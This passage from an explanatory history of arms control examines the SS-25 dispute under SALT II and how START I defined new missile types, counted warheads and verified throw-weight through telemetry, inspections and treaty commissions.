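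### What the later figures show

The two guide pages, which the Federation last updated in 2000, allow a direct comparison of the missiles. The SS-13 ranges cover three versions of that missile.

| Parameter | SS-13 | SS-25 | SS-25 compared with SS-13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages and propellant | 3, solid | 3, solid | Same |
| Length | 21.1 to 21.3 m | 20.5 to 21.5 m | 4% shorter to 2% longer |
| Length without warhead | 19.7 to 19.8 m | 18.5 m | 6 to 7% shorter |
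| Largest diameter | 1.95 to 2.0 m | 1.80 m | 8 to 10% narrower |
| Launch weight | 46.1 to 51.9 t | 45.1 t | 2 to 13% lighter |
| Payload | 500 to 1,400 kg | 1,000 kg | 29% less to 100% more |

The SS-25 carried roughly twice as much as the SS-13 over about the same distance. It could carry 1,000 kilograms 10,500 kilometers, while the SS-13 could carry a 500-kilogram nose cone 10,000 to 12,000 kilometers. By this comparison, the American figure of 50 percent seems low. The SS-13 could also carry 1,400 kilograms, which appears to support the Soviet claim, but only for 4,000 to 5,000 kilometers, which is too short to reach the United States from its base.

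SALT II did not specify how far a missile had to carry its throw-weight, so one could have argued for using the SS-13's heavier payload. START I later narrowed this gap. Its *Throw-Weight Protocol* required the demonstrated throw-weight of a new type of ICBM to be at least as much as the missile could deliver to 11,000 kilometers. If the same distance is used for the SS-13, the lighter payload is the relevant one. For existing missiles, the two governments agreed on values and recorded them to the nearest 50 kilograms, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*. That rounding could change a 500-kilogram payload by up to five percent, SALT II's entire tolerance, but it could not hide a difference of 50 percent.

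The case against the SS-25 is stronger when the missile is compared with each version of the SS-13 separately. The first version was within five percent of the SS-25 in launch weight, if the lowest estimate is right, but its payload was only 545 kilograms. The second could match the SS-25's payload over a shorter distance, but the SS-25 was 13 percent lighter at launch. The third could carry up to 1,000 kilograms, but the SS-25 was ten percent lighter and ten percent narrower. Under the treaty, any one of these differences was enough to make the SS-25 a new type.

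The SS-13's 545 kilograms is the Western estimate of 1,200 pounds converted to metric units, so it can't confirm what American intelligence believed. The guide also lists the SS-25's first stage as 1.86 meters in diameter, which is wider than the 1.80 it lists for the whole missile. The 1.86 figure would be within five percent of the SS-13's 1.95, so the conclusion about diameter is shaky. The throw-weight conclusion is firmer, because only a very large error would bring the two missiles within five percent at the same range.

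The SS-25's lower launch weight may help explain an earlier Soviet demand. In 1979 Soviet negotiators wanted to be able to shrink a missile by 12 percent without it counting as new, and the SS-25 weighed 10 to 13 percent less than the later SS-13s. American analysts already suspected that the Soviets wanted a loophole for a small single-warhead missile. The similar percentages could be a coincidence. If the negotiators did have the SS-25 in mind, the extra allowance would have helped with its diameter and most of the weight difference, but not with its throw-weight.

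The missile's history also counts against the Soviet account. The guide dates the order to develop it to 19 July 1977, almost two years before the signing of SALT II. It attributes the design to the Moscow Institute of Thermal Technology under Alexander Nadiradze, and says that the missile came from the institute's mobile missiles, the SS-16 and the intermediate-range SS-20. Sergei Korolev's bureau had designed the SS-13. But Nadiradze took over the SS-13 program in 1973, and the Federation's 1984 account describes the SS-16 as a follow-on to the SS-13, so a Soviet official could honestly have said that the SS-25 belonged to a line of missiles that began with the SS-13. Ancestry was not part of SALT II's test for a new type, however, and the SS-25's closer ancestor was the SS-16, which the treaty banned. In February 1985 the White House ordered a study of whether the SS-25 was consistent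 with that ban too.

In the 1978 negotiations, Gromyko wanted to exempt a new single-warhead missile, which American observers took to be a solid-fuel successor to the SS-11. The SS-25 had one warhead, used solid fuel and replaced the SS-11. If it was the same missile, the Soviet government had treated it as new while asking for permission to build it, and began to call it old only after using its one exemption on the SS-24.

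Soviet archives have not yet settled the matter. Podvig translated an undated note on mobile missiles, probably written between 1988 and 1990, from Vitalii Kataev's papers at the Hoover Institution. The note suggests renegotiating the definition of throw-weight to allow "modular" ICBMs, so Soviet officials seem to have regarded the definition as a real constraint. It does not discuss how the SS-25 got its dimensions.

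### Midgetman and the end of the limits

Even a proven violation would have broken only a political commitment that each side had made to observe SALT II, not a legal obligation. Reagan explained that international law had obliged both countries not to defeat the treaty's purpose while ratification was pending. That obligation ended in 1981, when the United States made clear that it would not ratify, and the SS-25 first flew successfully in 1983. The Federation of American Scientists called it "a tricky business" to accuse another country of violating a treaty that one has refused to ratify.

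The military harm from the SS-25 was also doubtful. Mobile missiles are hard to destroy in a first strike, and missiles with a single warhead are less useful for launching a first strike. The Scowcroft Commission, a panel that had advised Reagan on nuclear forces, favored a move toward missiles of this kind. The United States was planning its own, the Midgetman, for 1992, although it had already chosen the MX as its one new type.

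This gives some support to the Soviet complaint about American motives, though it doesn't show that the charge was false. The administration was committed to both missiles by early 1984, when it still called the SS-25 only a probable violation. In June 1985 Reagan declared that the SS-25 violation "cannot be corrected by the Soviet Union" and, as Miller reported, reserved the right to respond with a new American ICBM.

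Reagan's wording also left little to negotiate, because the ban covered flight tests, which the Soviet Union could not undo. The Soviets could still have dismantled the missiles or fitted a heavier reentry vehicle, but neither step would have changed the American finding that the tests had already broken the limit.

On 27 May 1986, five months after SALT II would have expired by its own terms, Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, from early 1987, gives continuing Soviet noncompliance as the primary reason, and the SS-25 was part of that complaint. A few days after the announcement, Weinberger said that the Soviet Union had deployed 72 SS-25s and that each was a violation.

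The Standing Consultative Commission held a special session that July at Soviet request. The United States offered to deploy no more strategic delivery vehicles or ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union had and proposed mutual restraint, but the Soviet Union declined. On 28 November 1986 the United States deployed its 131st heavy bomber equipped for cruise missiles, exceeding the treaty's limits. The administration then dropped SALT II from the main findings of its compliance reports. The Soviet Union went on deploying the SS-25 and had 288 when the two countries signed START I in 1991.

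## Why did START make it harder for a missile to count as new?

SALT II banned nearly all new types of ICBM, so a government that had changed a missile wanted it treated as an old type. START I allowed most new types and counted each type as carrying a set number of warheads. A government might therefore want an old missile treated as new to get a different warhead count. To make that difficult, the negotiators required a new type to differ from existing types by more than SALT II had required on most parameters.

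Article V of START again allowed "modernization and replacement". It banned new types of heavy missile but left both sides free to develop lighter ones. The treaty mainly limited totals. In the Federation of American Scientists' text, each side had seven years to cut its deployed missiles and heavy bombers to 1,600 and their warheads to 6,000, with at most 4,900 of those warheads on ballistic missiles. The deployed missiles' total throw-weight could not exceed 3,600 tonnes.

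### What an owner could gain

The two sides recorded a warhead count for each existing missile type in a data annex, the Memorandum of Understanding. Every missile of that type counted as carrying that many warheads, whatever it really carried. The owner could never raise the count, or test or deploy the missile with more warheads. It could lower the count, which negotiators called "downloading", but only for three types on each side and by a total of 1,250 warheads.

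These restrictions did not apply to a new type, because its warhead count was based on its own flight tests. A country could therefore gain by relabeling an existing missile as a new type. A single-warhead missile relabeled this way could carry three warheads, and a ten-warhead missile might count as having only four or five without using up any of the downloading allowance.

Relabeling could also hide warheads. Suppose a country has 300 single-warhead missiles and deploys 50 of a slightly altered version that carries three warheads. The official count is 450 warheads. But if the two versions are nearly identical, the other side may be unable to tell whether the 300 older missiles have also received the three-warhead front section, which would bring the true total to 1,050. In a fact sheet on the treaty, the White House described the constraints on new types as a way to keep the counting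 rules accurate and prevent undercounting.

START also limited how many warheads a new type of ICBM could carry if a country had downloaded, or removed warheads from, an existing type. The new type could carry no more than the lowest number to which the country had reduced any existing type, not counting reductions on the Minuteman III. Without this rule, a country could have removed warheads from its old missiles, used the room under the ceiling for a new missile with many warheads, and kept the empty places on the old missiles to refill later.

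### The definition

The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, the official American commentary on the treaty's definitions, gives the criteria. A missile counted as new if it differed from every previously declared type in at least one of the ways listed in the right-hand column.

| Parameter | New under SALT II | New under START I |
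|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any change | Any change |
| Propellant of any stage (liquid or solid) | Any change | Any change |
| Launch weight | Change of more than 5% | Change of at least 10% |
| Length | Change of more than 5%, whole missile | Change of at least 10%, without the front section |
| Length of first stage | Not used | Change of at least 10% |
| Diameter | Change of more than 5%, at the widest point | Change of at least 5%, first stage |
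| Throw-weight | Change of more than 5% | Increase of at least 21%, if the first stage also changes in length by at least 5% |

SALT II's rule applied only to ICBMs, while START's also covered SLBMs. Under most of the START criteria, a missile could become new by shrinking as well as by growing. For throw-weight, only an increase counted, so an owner could not create a new type just by removing part of the load.

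A missile could meet a different criterion in each comparison with an old type. It might differ from one type in its number of stages, from a second in its propellant and from a third in the diameter of its first stage. But it had to meet both parts of the throw-weight criterion against the same old type. An owner could not combine a 21 percent increase in throw-weight over one type with a five percent change in first-stage length from another.

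The Soviet Union had needed only one old missile that matched the SS-25 under SALT II, but a government that wanted its missile to count as new under START needed it to differ from every missile on the list.

START's list of existing types was much clearer than SALT II's. It named 18 types, 12 of them Soviet, and any new type that a side declared later became another baseline. Retired missiles stayed on the list as baselines too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements* explains that the two sides kept the dimensions of retired types on record partly for this purpose. So a country could not withdraw a missile, wait a few years and bring it back as new.

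The list included the SS-13 and the SS-25 as separate types, which settled the old dispute for counting purposes. The Soviet names still reflected that dispute. The SS-13 was the RS-12 and the SS-25 was the RS-12M, with the M presumably standing for "modernized".

If START's definition had applied in 1983, the SS-25 would have been harder to count as new than it was under SALT II. By the later figures, its length without the warhead was too close to the SS-13's to make it new, and its launch weight and first-stage diameter may or may not have differed enough. Its throw-weight at intercontinental range was far more than 21 percent greater than the SS-13's, but that would have counted only if the length of the first stage had also changed by five percent.

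According to the American commentary, the definition was meant to require significant work, including engineering and flight tests, before a government could claim a new type. The parameters fit this purpose. The negotiators left out the front section so that a longer nose would not make a missile new. They also measured the first stage by its solid rocket motor, or by the combined length of its liquid propellant tanks, so that a longer connecting section would not count either. The lower threshold for diameter makes geometrical sense, whether or not the negotiators reasoned this way, because making a stage five percent wider adds about as much volume as making it ten percent longer (1.05² ≈ 1.10).

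The criterion for stages was easier to satisfy. The US research booster STARS used the first two stages of the retired Polaris A-3 missile and added a third. The two governments agreed that it was not a Polaris A-3 because it had a different number of stages. STARS was not a weapon, so the decision had little consequence, but it shows that adding one motor to old hardware could satisfy this criterion.

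### One missile under both treaties

The imaginary three-stage, solid-fuel missile from the SALT II example weighs 45 tonnes at launch and has a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms. Suppose its first stage is eight meters long. The owner raises the throw-weight by 30 percent, to 1,300 kilograms, and every other measurement by four percent. The first stage is now 8.32 meters long and the missile weighs 46.8 tonnes.

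This missile would have counted as a new type under SALT II, since 30 percent is well above five percent. If the owner had already used its one exemption, it could not have tested the missile.

Under START the missile is still the old type. The four percent changes are all too small to count, and the 30 percent increase in throw-weight doesn't count because the first stage has grown by only four percent. If the owner lengthens the first stage by another eight centimeters, to 8.40 meters, the increase in length reaches five percent and the missile counts as new, as long as it also differs from every other declared ICBM.

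The shorter version would also have broken a different rule. A protocol to the treaty, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, barred each side from raising an existing type's throw-weight more than 21 percent above its initial value. The owner would have to reduce the 8.32-meter version's throw-weight to 1,210 kilograms, but could keep all 1,300 on the 8.40-meter version. The extra eight centimeters would make no military difference, but they would require a different first-stage motor, which the other side would be more likely to notice than a change in payload.

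START's definition was easier to meet in at least one respect. Suppose the owner lengthens a missile's first stage from 8 meters to 8.9 and shortens the second stage by the same amount, without changing the missile's overall measurements. The missile would still have counted as the old type under SALT II, which had no test for individual stages, but the 11 percent change in the first stage would have made it new under START.

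### How many warheads a new type counted for

START counted each missile of a new type as having at least the largest number of reentry vehicles tested on that type. Simulated releases of reentry vehicles during a test also counted toward that number. But if the count had depended on flight tests alone, an owner could have tested a powerful missile with two small reentry vehicles, had it count as two, and later added four more.

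START therefore set a minimum, known as the 40 percent rule. To find it, one takes 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight, divides by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it, and goes down to the next smaller whole number:

minimum warheads = the nearest whole number below (0.4 × throw-weight ÷ weight of lightest reentry vehicle)

For the new missile with 1,300 kilograms of throw-weight, 40 percent is 520 kilograms. If its lightest reentry vehicle weighs 150 kilograms, dividing 520 by 150 gives 3.47, so the minimum is three. The missile would count as carrying three reentry vehicles even if the owner had only tested it with two. If the owner had tested it with four, it would count as carrying four. With a single 600-kilogram reentry vehicle, the result is below one, so the count comes from flight tests and is one.

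The minimum would rarely have affected a fully loaded missile, because its reentry vehicles normally took up more than 40 percent of the throw-weight. It mattered for missiles with a lot of unused lifting power.

START's rule on reentry vehicle weight was also less strict than SALT II's, which required the reentry vehicle on certain single-warhead missiles to weigh at least half the throw-weight. Under START, a new single-warhead missile counted as having one warhead if its reentry vehicle weighed at least a fifth of the throw-weight, or 260 kilograms in this example. A country could use a lighter one without breaking the treaty, but it had to count the missile as having more warheads.

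The treaty made an exception for up to two new types per side that had several reentry vehicles and a front section of "a fundamentally new design". The two governments were to agree whether the 40 percent rule applied to these types in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the treaty's forum for such questions. Until they agreed, only the flight tests counted. The negotiators did not say what a fundamentally new design would be. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements*, it could not have the essential features of any existing front section with multiple reentry vehicles, and in particular it could not have a bus that released them one after another toward different targets. The treaty therefore had a second, much vaguer definition of "new", though the limit of two types presumably kept the risk small.

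### Variants and prototypes

Because the thresholds were high, an owner could change a missile a good deal without creating a new type. To track these smaller changes, START required the owner to declare a "variant" when a dimension differed by more than three percent from another missile of the same type, but not by enough to make the missile a new type. The owner could also choose to declare a variant for a smaller difference. A variant remained part of its type and had the type's number of warheads. The version of the imaginary missile with four percent changes would be a variant if its owner kept its throw-weight within the 21 percent limit.

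A new type began as a "prototype" and did not count toward the treaty's totals. It stayed a prototype only while its owner had tested no more than 20 of the missiles, had deployed no launchers for them, and had not yet assigned the type a warhead number or throw-weight for counting. This let a government alter or cancel a missile before the missile counted toward the totals. SALT II had similarly let a government settle the design of its one permitted new type during testing. A government could not keep prototypes at submarine bases or at the maintenance facilities of ICBM bases. When the two presidents signed START, the American Midgetman was a prototype, and the United States no longer had to choose between it and the MX.

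### Heavy missiles and changes of base

START used numerical thresholds to define the old distinction between light and heavy missiles. A missile was heavy if its launch weight exceeded 106,000 kilograms or its throw-weight exceeded 4,350 kilograms. Both figures came from the data recorded for the Soviet SS-19. The treaty banned new types of heavy ICBM and all heavy SLBMs.

A strict definition of a new type gives a country more room to upgrade its existing missiles, and American officials saw this danger with the SS-18, the existing Soviet heavy missile. In September 1990, *Memorandum From Arnold Kanter of the National Security Council Staff* advised the United States to insist at least on a Soviet promise not to increase the SS-18's launch weight or throw-weight. Without that promise, it warned, the American definition of new types would give the Soviets "a free ride" on further upgrades.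 The signed treaty banned any increase in either value for existing heavy ICBMs, so the Soviets could not use the 21 percent allowance for the SS-18.

START also closed a loophole that could have come from comparing ICBMs only with ICBMs and SLBMs only with SLBMs. A country could have moved a missile from a submarine to a silo and claimed it was new because it differed from every declared ICBM. Under START's definitions, a missile moved this way kept its old type, and every missile of that type then counted as both an ICBM and an SLBM. The owner gained no new warhead number and had to obey the rules for both kinds. The treaty banned putting SLBMs on mobile land launchers.

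### How the threshold became 21 percent

According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, President George H. W. Bush told his advisers to move quickly toward an agreement after the Gulf War of early 1991, when the Soviet economy was in steep decline. The definition of a new type was one of the last obstacles. The two sides had already agreed on the other criteria when the Soviets asked to add throw-weight.

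Bush set out the American objection in *Letter From President Bush to Soviet President Gorbachev*, which reached the Soviet foreign minister on 7 June. He warned that if it were easy to declare a missile new, there would be "a clear path to evade START limits". He also worried about verification, because the two sides would constantly argue about the boundary if neither could be sure where it lay. The SS-25 had already caused years of such arguments. Bush added that the criteria should not be designed to suit missiles under development that one side wanted to count as new. He probably had a Soviet program in mind, although he didn't name one.

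He nevertheless offered a compromise. A missile would be new if its throw-weight was at least 30 percent greater than its predecessor's and its first stage differed in length by at least five percent.

A week later, Mikhail Gorbachev replied with the opposite worry in *Letter From Soviet President Gorbachev to President Bush*. A country could develop a new missile for its existing launchers with the same size, fuel and number of stages as the old one but much more throw-weight. With a 30 percent threshold, this missile could gain almost a third in throw-weight and still count as old. It could carry a third more warheads than the treaty counted, and the 40 percent rule would not apply to it. Gorbachev proposed a threshold of 15 percent, with the same five percent change in the first stage, and said that a mutually acceptable figure must lie between 10 and 30 percent.

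That range encouraged US officials. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1991) contains their internal assessment from the next day. They noted that the Soviet side had proposed five and ten percent at an earlier meeting in Houston. They judged that the United States needed at least 20 to 25 percent, and they expected to get it. They called Gorbachev's arguments against a higher figure "spurious".

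That seems too dismissive. The United States wanted to limit downloading because a country could quickly add warheads to missiles with empty places, and an old missile with 30 percent more throw-weight presents much the same risk. But Gorbachev could have addressed that danger by proposing a cap on the throw-weight of existing types, which would have removed it without making it easier to declare a new type. The Soviet preference for a low threshold makes more sense if Moscow also had a missile it wanted to call new.

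On 14 July the two foreign ministers announced that only one issue remained. The Los Angeles Times' *Only One Issue Bars Arms Pact, Baker Reports* described it as a highly technical question about the definition of throw-weight. Bush and Gorbachev resolved it over lunch in London a few days later, after the G-7 summit, by agreeing on 21 percent. The account of the lunch comes from Edward Rowny, a retired general and former chief American negotiator at START, in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. He remembered the Soviets refusing to include throw-weight in the definition, but the letters from June show that they had asked for it and the Americans had resisted, so his memory of the positions is probably wrong.

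The final figure was closer to Gorbachev's 15 percent than to Bush's 30, but still just inside the range that American officials had set for themselves. The same figure capped throw-weight increases for existing types, which addressed much of Gorbachev's concern. An old missile could now gain about a fifth, compared with nearly a third under Bush's offer.

START normally set the test distance for a new ICBM at 11,000 kilometers but lowered it to 10,000 if the missile could not fly farther. The SS-25 had already carried its greatest throw-weight a little over 10,000 kilometers. American officials feared that the Soviets could use the shorter distance to show a large increase in throw-weight over the SS-25 without much redesign. The negotiators therefore added a clause requiring the full 11,000 kilometers for any missile claimed as new because it had more throw-weight than the SS-25.

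The other detail was launch weight, which the two sides had not yet agreed how to measure. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1991) records that, at the last session in Geneva on 29 July, they promised to agree on a method before either side deployed a missile declared new because of its launch weight. They also promised not to prolong the talks to delay the other side's missile.

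## How could each side check the other's numbers?

In the SALT II years, neither side could weigh or measure the other's missiles directly, so each had to estimate the numbers from a distance. Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1979 that American arms control planning had shifted its focus from missiles to their launchers around 1966 because launchers were easier to monitor. The five percent rule returned the focus to missiles, even though they were harder to monitor.

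### Estimates from photographs and radio signals

The number of stages and the type of propellant were the easiest to establish. Brandwein's *Telemetry Analysis*, a secret CIA article released in 1994, explains how analysts used telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to its own engineers during a test flight. A recording of fair quality usually showed whether the missile burned liquid or solid fuel and whether it had more than one stage, since acceleration drops when one stage burns out and returns when the next ignites.

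Photographs were the natural source for length and diameter. In 1972 Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, called photo reconnaissance satellites the primary means of verifying SALT, as The Space Review recounts. But a satellite can't photograph a missile inside a closed silo, and small differences in diameter are hard to measure. On the imaginary missile from the SALT II example, five percent of the diameter is only nine centimeters, compared with a meter for five percent of the length. Mobile missiles were even harder to measure because they traveled in launch canisters. The Federation of American Scientists lists the SS-25's canister as 2.0 meters wide and the missile inside it as 1.80 meters, so even a perfect measurement of the canister would have overstated the missile's diameter by 11 percent.

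Photographs do not show launch weight or throw-weight, so analysts relied on telemetry and tracking. The most useful signal was acceleration. As a missile with constant thrust burns propellant, it gets lighter and its acceleration rises along a predictable curve. Analysts could extend that curve past engine shutdown to find when the acceleration would have become infinite, which is when the missile's weight would have reached zero if it had kept falling at the same rate.

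In Brandwein's example, the second stage ignites at 105 seconds and shuts down at 250, and the extended curve reaches infinity at 308. The stage burned propellant for 145 seconds, and burning the weight left at shutdown at the same rate would have taken another 58 seconds. The payload and empty stage together therefore weighed 58/145, or 40 percent, as much as the propellant burned.

This gives a ratio, and the analyst needed at least one actual weight to turn it into kilograms. The analyst then had to subtract the weight of the empty stage, which could greatly magnify an error. Suppose the stage and its payload together weighed 4,000 kilograms after burnout. If the empty stage weighs 3,000 kilograms, the payload is 1,000. If it weighs 2,900, the payload is 1,100. An error of about three percent in the weight of the empty stage becomes an error of about ten percent in throw-weight, twice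 SALT II's tolerance.

Analysts could work out a missile's size, which helped them estimate its weight. Liquid sloshes in a tank at a rate that depends on the tank's diameter and the missile's acceleration. The pipe that carries propellant past the lower tank vibrates somewhat like an organ pipe. A longer pipe has a lower pitch, so the pitch indicated the length of that tank. These methods needed liquid fuel. All the major Soviet ballistic missiles used it when Brandwein was writing, whereas the SS-13 and the SS-25 both burned solid fuel.

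Launch weight was also difficult to estimate because listening posts could usually pick up a missile only after it rose above their horizon, and by then the first stage, the heaviest part, had finished most of its burn. Bernard (2016), in *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War*, a history published by the National Security Agency, describes how the United States placed its equipment on land, at sea, in the air and in space. One system, on Shemya Island in Alaska, collected signals from missiles coming down on the Kamchatka peninsula. Bernard stresses that no single kind of sensor was enough. Radar tracking, for example, could help analysts interpret the telemetry, because they calibrated the acceleration readings by reconstructing the missile's path from data such as its position and speed at burnout. Each estimate depended on earlier ones, however, and Brandwein warned that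 one wrong conclusion would lead to errors in the rest.

### A hypothetical error calculation

Suppose that American analysts can estimate an old missile's throw-weight with a typical error of four percent and a new missile's with a typical error of three percent. Both figures are hypothetical. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, with "typical" meaning one standard deviation, the typical error in comparing the two missiles is about

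√(4² + 3²) = 5 percent,

which is as large as the threshold itself.

| True change in throw-weight | Chance that the estimates differ by more than 5% |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| 5% increase | 52% |
| 10% increase | 84% |
| 20% increase | 99.9% |

A government that alleged a violation whenever its estimates differed by more than five percent would wrongly accuse the owner of an unchanged missile about a third of the time. It would also miss a ten percent increase about one time in six. Waiting until it was 95 percent confident that the true increase exceeded five percent would reduce false accusations, but it would then need to see an apparent increase of about 13 percent (5 + 1.645 × 5) and would miss a true ten percent increase about three times in four.

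By watching more test flights, analysts could learn the new missile's throw-weight almost exactly. But the four percent error for the old missile would remain if its tests were over, so they would still need to see an increase of nearly 12 percent.

Errors of this size could not explain the 50 percent difference that the United States alleged between the SS-25 and the SS-13.

### The dispute over encryption

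A test missile typically sent 40 to 60 channels of telemetry, with data such as its speed, fuel consumption and release of warheads. According to the Washington Post, the Soviet Union had encoded some of its channels since the mid-1970s. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out in 1984 that the United States had also encrypted data from some of its tests. For several years Washington forbade its negotiators to mention telemetry, because it did not want to reveal what it could intercept, and the two sides began discussing the subject only after a Soviet negotiator used the word.

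The CIA wanted a complete ban on encrypting telemetry. The Carter administration rejected this, partly because a ban would have restricted American tests too and partly because its negotiators thought the Soviets would never accept one. SALT II instead let each side encrypt its telemetry except when this "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

American officials tried to clarify what that meant by citing a particular flight. On 29 July 1978, the Soviet Union had tested an SS-18 and for the first time encoded data that would have helped the United States determine throw-weight and the characteristics of the reentry vehicles. It did so again on 21 December, while Cyrus Vance was in the middle of talks on the treaty, according to the press report *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*. Two days later, Vance reported in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President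 Carter* that he had told Gromyko that encoding data as in the July test would impede verification, and that Gromyko "did not contradict" him.

The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, also accepted a note from Vance that named both tests. By the American account, the Soviet side went further at the Vienna summit in June 1979 and said that information about parameters covered by the treaty must not be encrypted. But the two sides had no agreed criteria for deciding when encryption impeded verification, according to the staff report that accompanied the treaty.

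Soviet encryption of missile telemetry rose sharply around 1981. Reported estimates of the encrypted share ranged from 30 to 98 percent, and the missiles affected included the SS-24, the SS-25 and a new submarine missile, the SS-N-20. In 1987 the White House said that "almost total encryption" had impeded American efforts to verify key provisions of SALT II. The Soviet government maintained that the treaty allowed its encryption. It reportedly offered to discuss the issue if the United States would say which channels it needed, and American officials replied that the Soviets already knew.

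Both governments had reasons for their answers. Brandwein's analysts had no list showing which channel carried which measurement and had to work it out, so naming the channels they needed would have told Moscow which ones they understood. But unless Washington named those channels, Soviet officials could claim that whatever they encoded was irrelevant. The Federation of American Scientists urged Washington to name them, arguing that this would reveal little if the Soviets were already encoding them. That is true of the channels themselves, but a full list might also have revealed something about American methods.

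The United States had the better case on this charge. The Federation doubted most of the administration's charges but thought this one "probably justified". Throw-weight was plainly a treaty parameter, and Vance had told Gromyko which practice he objected to. But American officials conceded that deciding when encryption went too far was a "judgment call", and the treaty gave neither side a way to prove its judgment right.

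Ralph Earle, the former American negotiator, suspected that the Soviets encoded more because the United States had made clear that it would not ratify the treaty. The increase began more than a year before the SS-25's first successful flight, which fits his explanation. But the Soviets may also have wanted to hide the SS-25, which was already under development and which, according to American officials, had the most extensive encryption of all.

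### What START required each side to reveal

START largely avoided the question of which channels mattered, because its rules covered all information that originated on the missile. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it banned encryption and jamming during flight tests, along with "encapsulation", which means recording data on board and recovering it later instead of broadcasting it. A limited number of tests were exempt. The two sides also exchanged tapes of their telemetry.

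To use a tape, analysts need a machine to play it and a key to its channels. The Defense Department's list of later agreements under START includes several on playback equipment, summaries of the tapes and data for analyzing them. These agreements presumably provided much of the information that Brandwein's analysts had been forced to guess.

The treaty also gave each side declared figures to check, which both governments updated every six months. They reported changes within five days, under the notification rules published by the Federation of American Scientists. The State Department's *Annex 11 to the Inspection Protocol* required the owner of a new type or variant to exhibit the assembled missile outside its canister and, separately, its first stage, so inspectors no longer had to infer a missile's length or diameter from satellite observations. Later, according to the Defense Department,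 the United States said it would also measure one SS-25 canister on a mobile launcher each year, and one for each variant of that missile.

If a government declared a missile new because of its launch weight, START gave the other side the right to weigh both the new missile and the old one, or to determine their weights by another agreed method. This right would have been very useful in the SS-25 dispute. Weighing both missiles would establish the baseline weight as well as the change. The right did not cover other grounds for declaring a missile new.

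### Throw-weight under START

START relied on flight tests and the owner's calculations to determine throw-weight. The State Department's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight* set a new type's throw-weight at the greatest its owner had demonstrated in flight. An owner could have kept that number low by testing with light loads, so the protocol also set a minimum equal to the load that an ICBM could carry 11,000 kilometers or an SLBM could carry 9,500 kilometers.

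The owner calculated that minimum by its own methods, but both sides had to make the same assumptions. They treated the Earth as a sphere that does not rotate, because rotation helps a missile flying east and hinders one flying west. They also ignored air resistance on the reentry vehicle and assumed that every stage started with a full load of propellant. They could assume that no more than one percent of the propellant in a solid-fuel stage, or two percent in a liquid-fuel stage, remained unused. Without that limit, an owner could have made a missile look weaker by assuming that it left much of its propellant unburned.

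The first seven flight tests normally did not count, presumably because a developer may try unusual loads before settling the design. An early test counted only if its throw-weight exceeded the highest value from the later tests by more than 20 percent or 250 kilograms, whichever was less. If the highest value from a new missile's later tests is 1,000 kilograms, the margin is 200 kilograms. An early flight with 1,150 kilograms would then not count, but one with 1,300 would set the missile's throw-weight at 1,300. This kept an owner from demonstrating a much heavier load early on and then having the missile count at a lower figure.

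The other side still had to check the result by national technical means. To help, the owner had to announce two flight tests in advance. These had to be either in the last year before the missile began to count toward the treaty's limits or among its last five flights before then. With readable telemetry and advance notice, American analysts would have known much more about a new missile than they had about the SS-25 in 1983.

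Better data could not settle disagreements over what to count. Most missiles with several warheads release their reentry vehicles from a separate bus, but on some the final stage aims and releases them, and throw-weight then also includes that stage and its remaining propellant. The United States thought the Soviet SS-N-23, a submarine missile, worked this way, but late in the negotiations the Soviet side insisted that it did not. On the last day of talks, the Americans accepted the Soviet calculation for this missile but reserved the right to contest the throw-weight of any later missile with a similar design.

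### The factory gate and the neutron test

START allowed each side to station monitors permanently at plants that produced mobile ICBMs, where they could inspect containers, canisters and vehicles leaving the plant. One such plant, the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant in Russia, assembled the SS-25. American monitors there also worked under the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement that banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and the two sides later agreed on how to do both kinds of monitoring at the same time. Monitors at the gate could count missiles much more reliably than a satellite could, and they made it harder to send out an undeclared missile.

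The INF Treaty banned the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads, but not the SS-25, which had one. American negotiators worried that a canister supposedly holding an SS-25 might conceal an SS-20. Three warheads produce a different pattern of fast neutrons from one, so the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors measure the neutrons coming from the canister. The two governments settled the procedure in December 1989.

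Inspectors could run the test without opening the canister. It worked because they had to choose between two known missiles that differed by a large, measurable amount. It could not have shown whether an SS-25 had gained five percent in throw-weight, and an SS-20 refitted with a single warhead might have passed as an SS-25.

### The two commissions

Each treaty had a standing commission where the two governments could raise doubts that measurements had not settled. The Standing Consultative Commission, set up in December 1972, consisted of a commissioner, a deputy and advisers from each side, who met privately in Geneva. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, said that privacy made the exchanges fairly candid. By then the United States had raised eight questions about Soviet compliance with SALT I. The Soviets had also raised several questions, and Graybeal considered one, about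 shelters over Minuteman silos, a legitimate concern. He also said that the two sides had discussed a suspicious Soviet air defense radar without exposing American intelligence sources.

The commission could "consider" questions, but it had no neutral member to settle them, and governments supplied information voluntarily. The United States could ask the commission about the SS-13's throw-weight but could not compel an answer.

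The commission also depended on governments wanting to use it. Graybeal advised raising doubts as soon as the facts were clear, because delay bred suspicion. The Reagan administration hesitated for months before raising the issue of encryption, reportedly because it did not want to lend legitimacy to a treaty the United States had not ratified. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that the administration heavily downplayed the commission from 1981 to 1985, and that public charges of cheating made useful discussion there even harder.

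START's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission had more information and produced dozens of agreements, many on practical matters such as measuring first stages and using radiation detectors. It too could act only if the parties agreed. If one side disputed the throw-weight declared for a new type, the figure given by the missile's owner applied until the commission resolved the dispute, so delay favored the owner.

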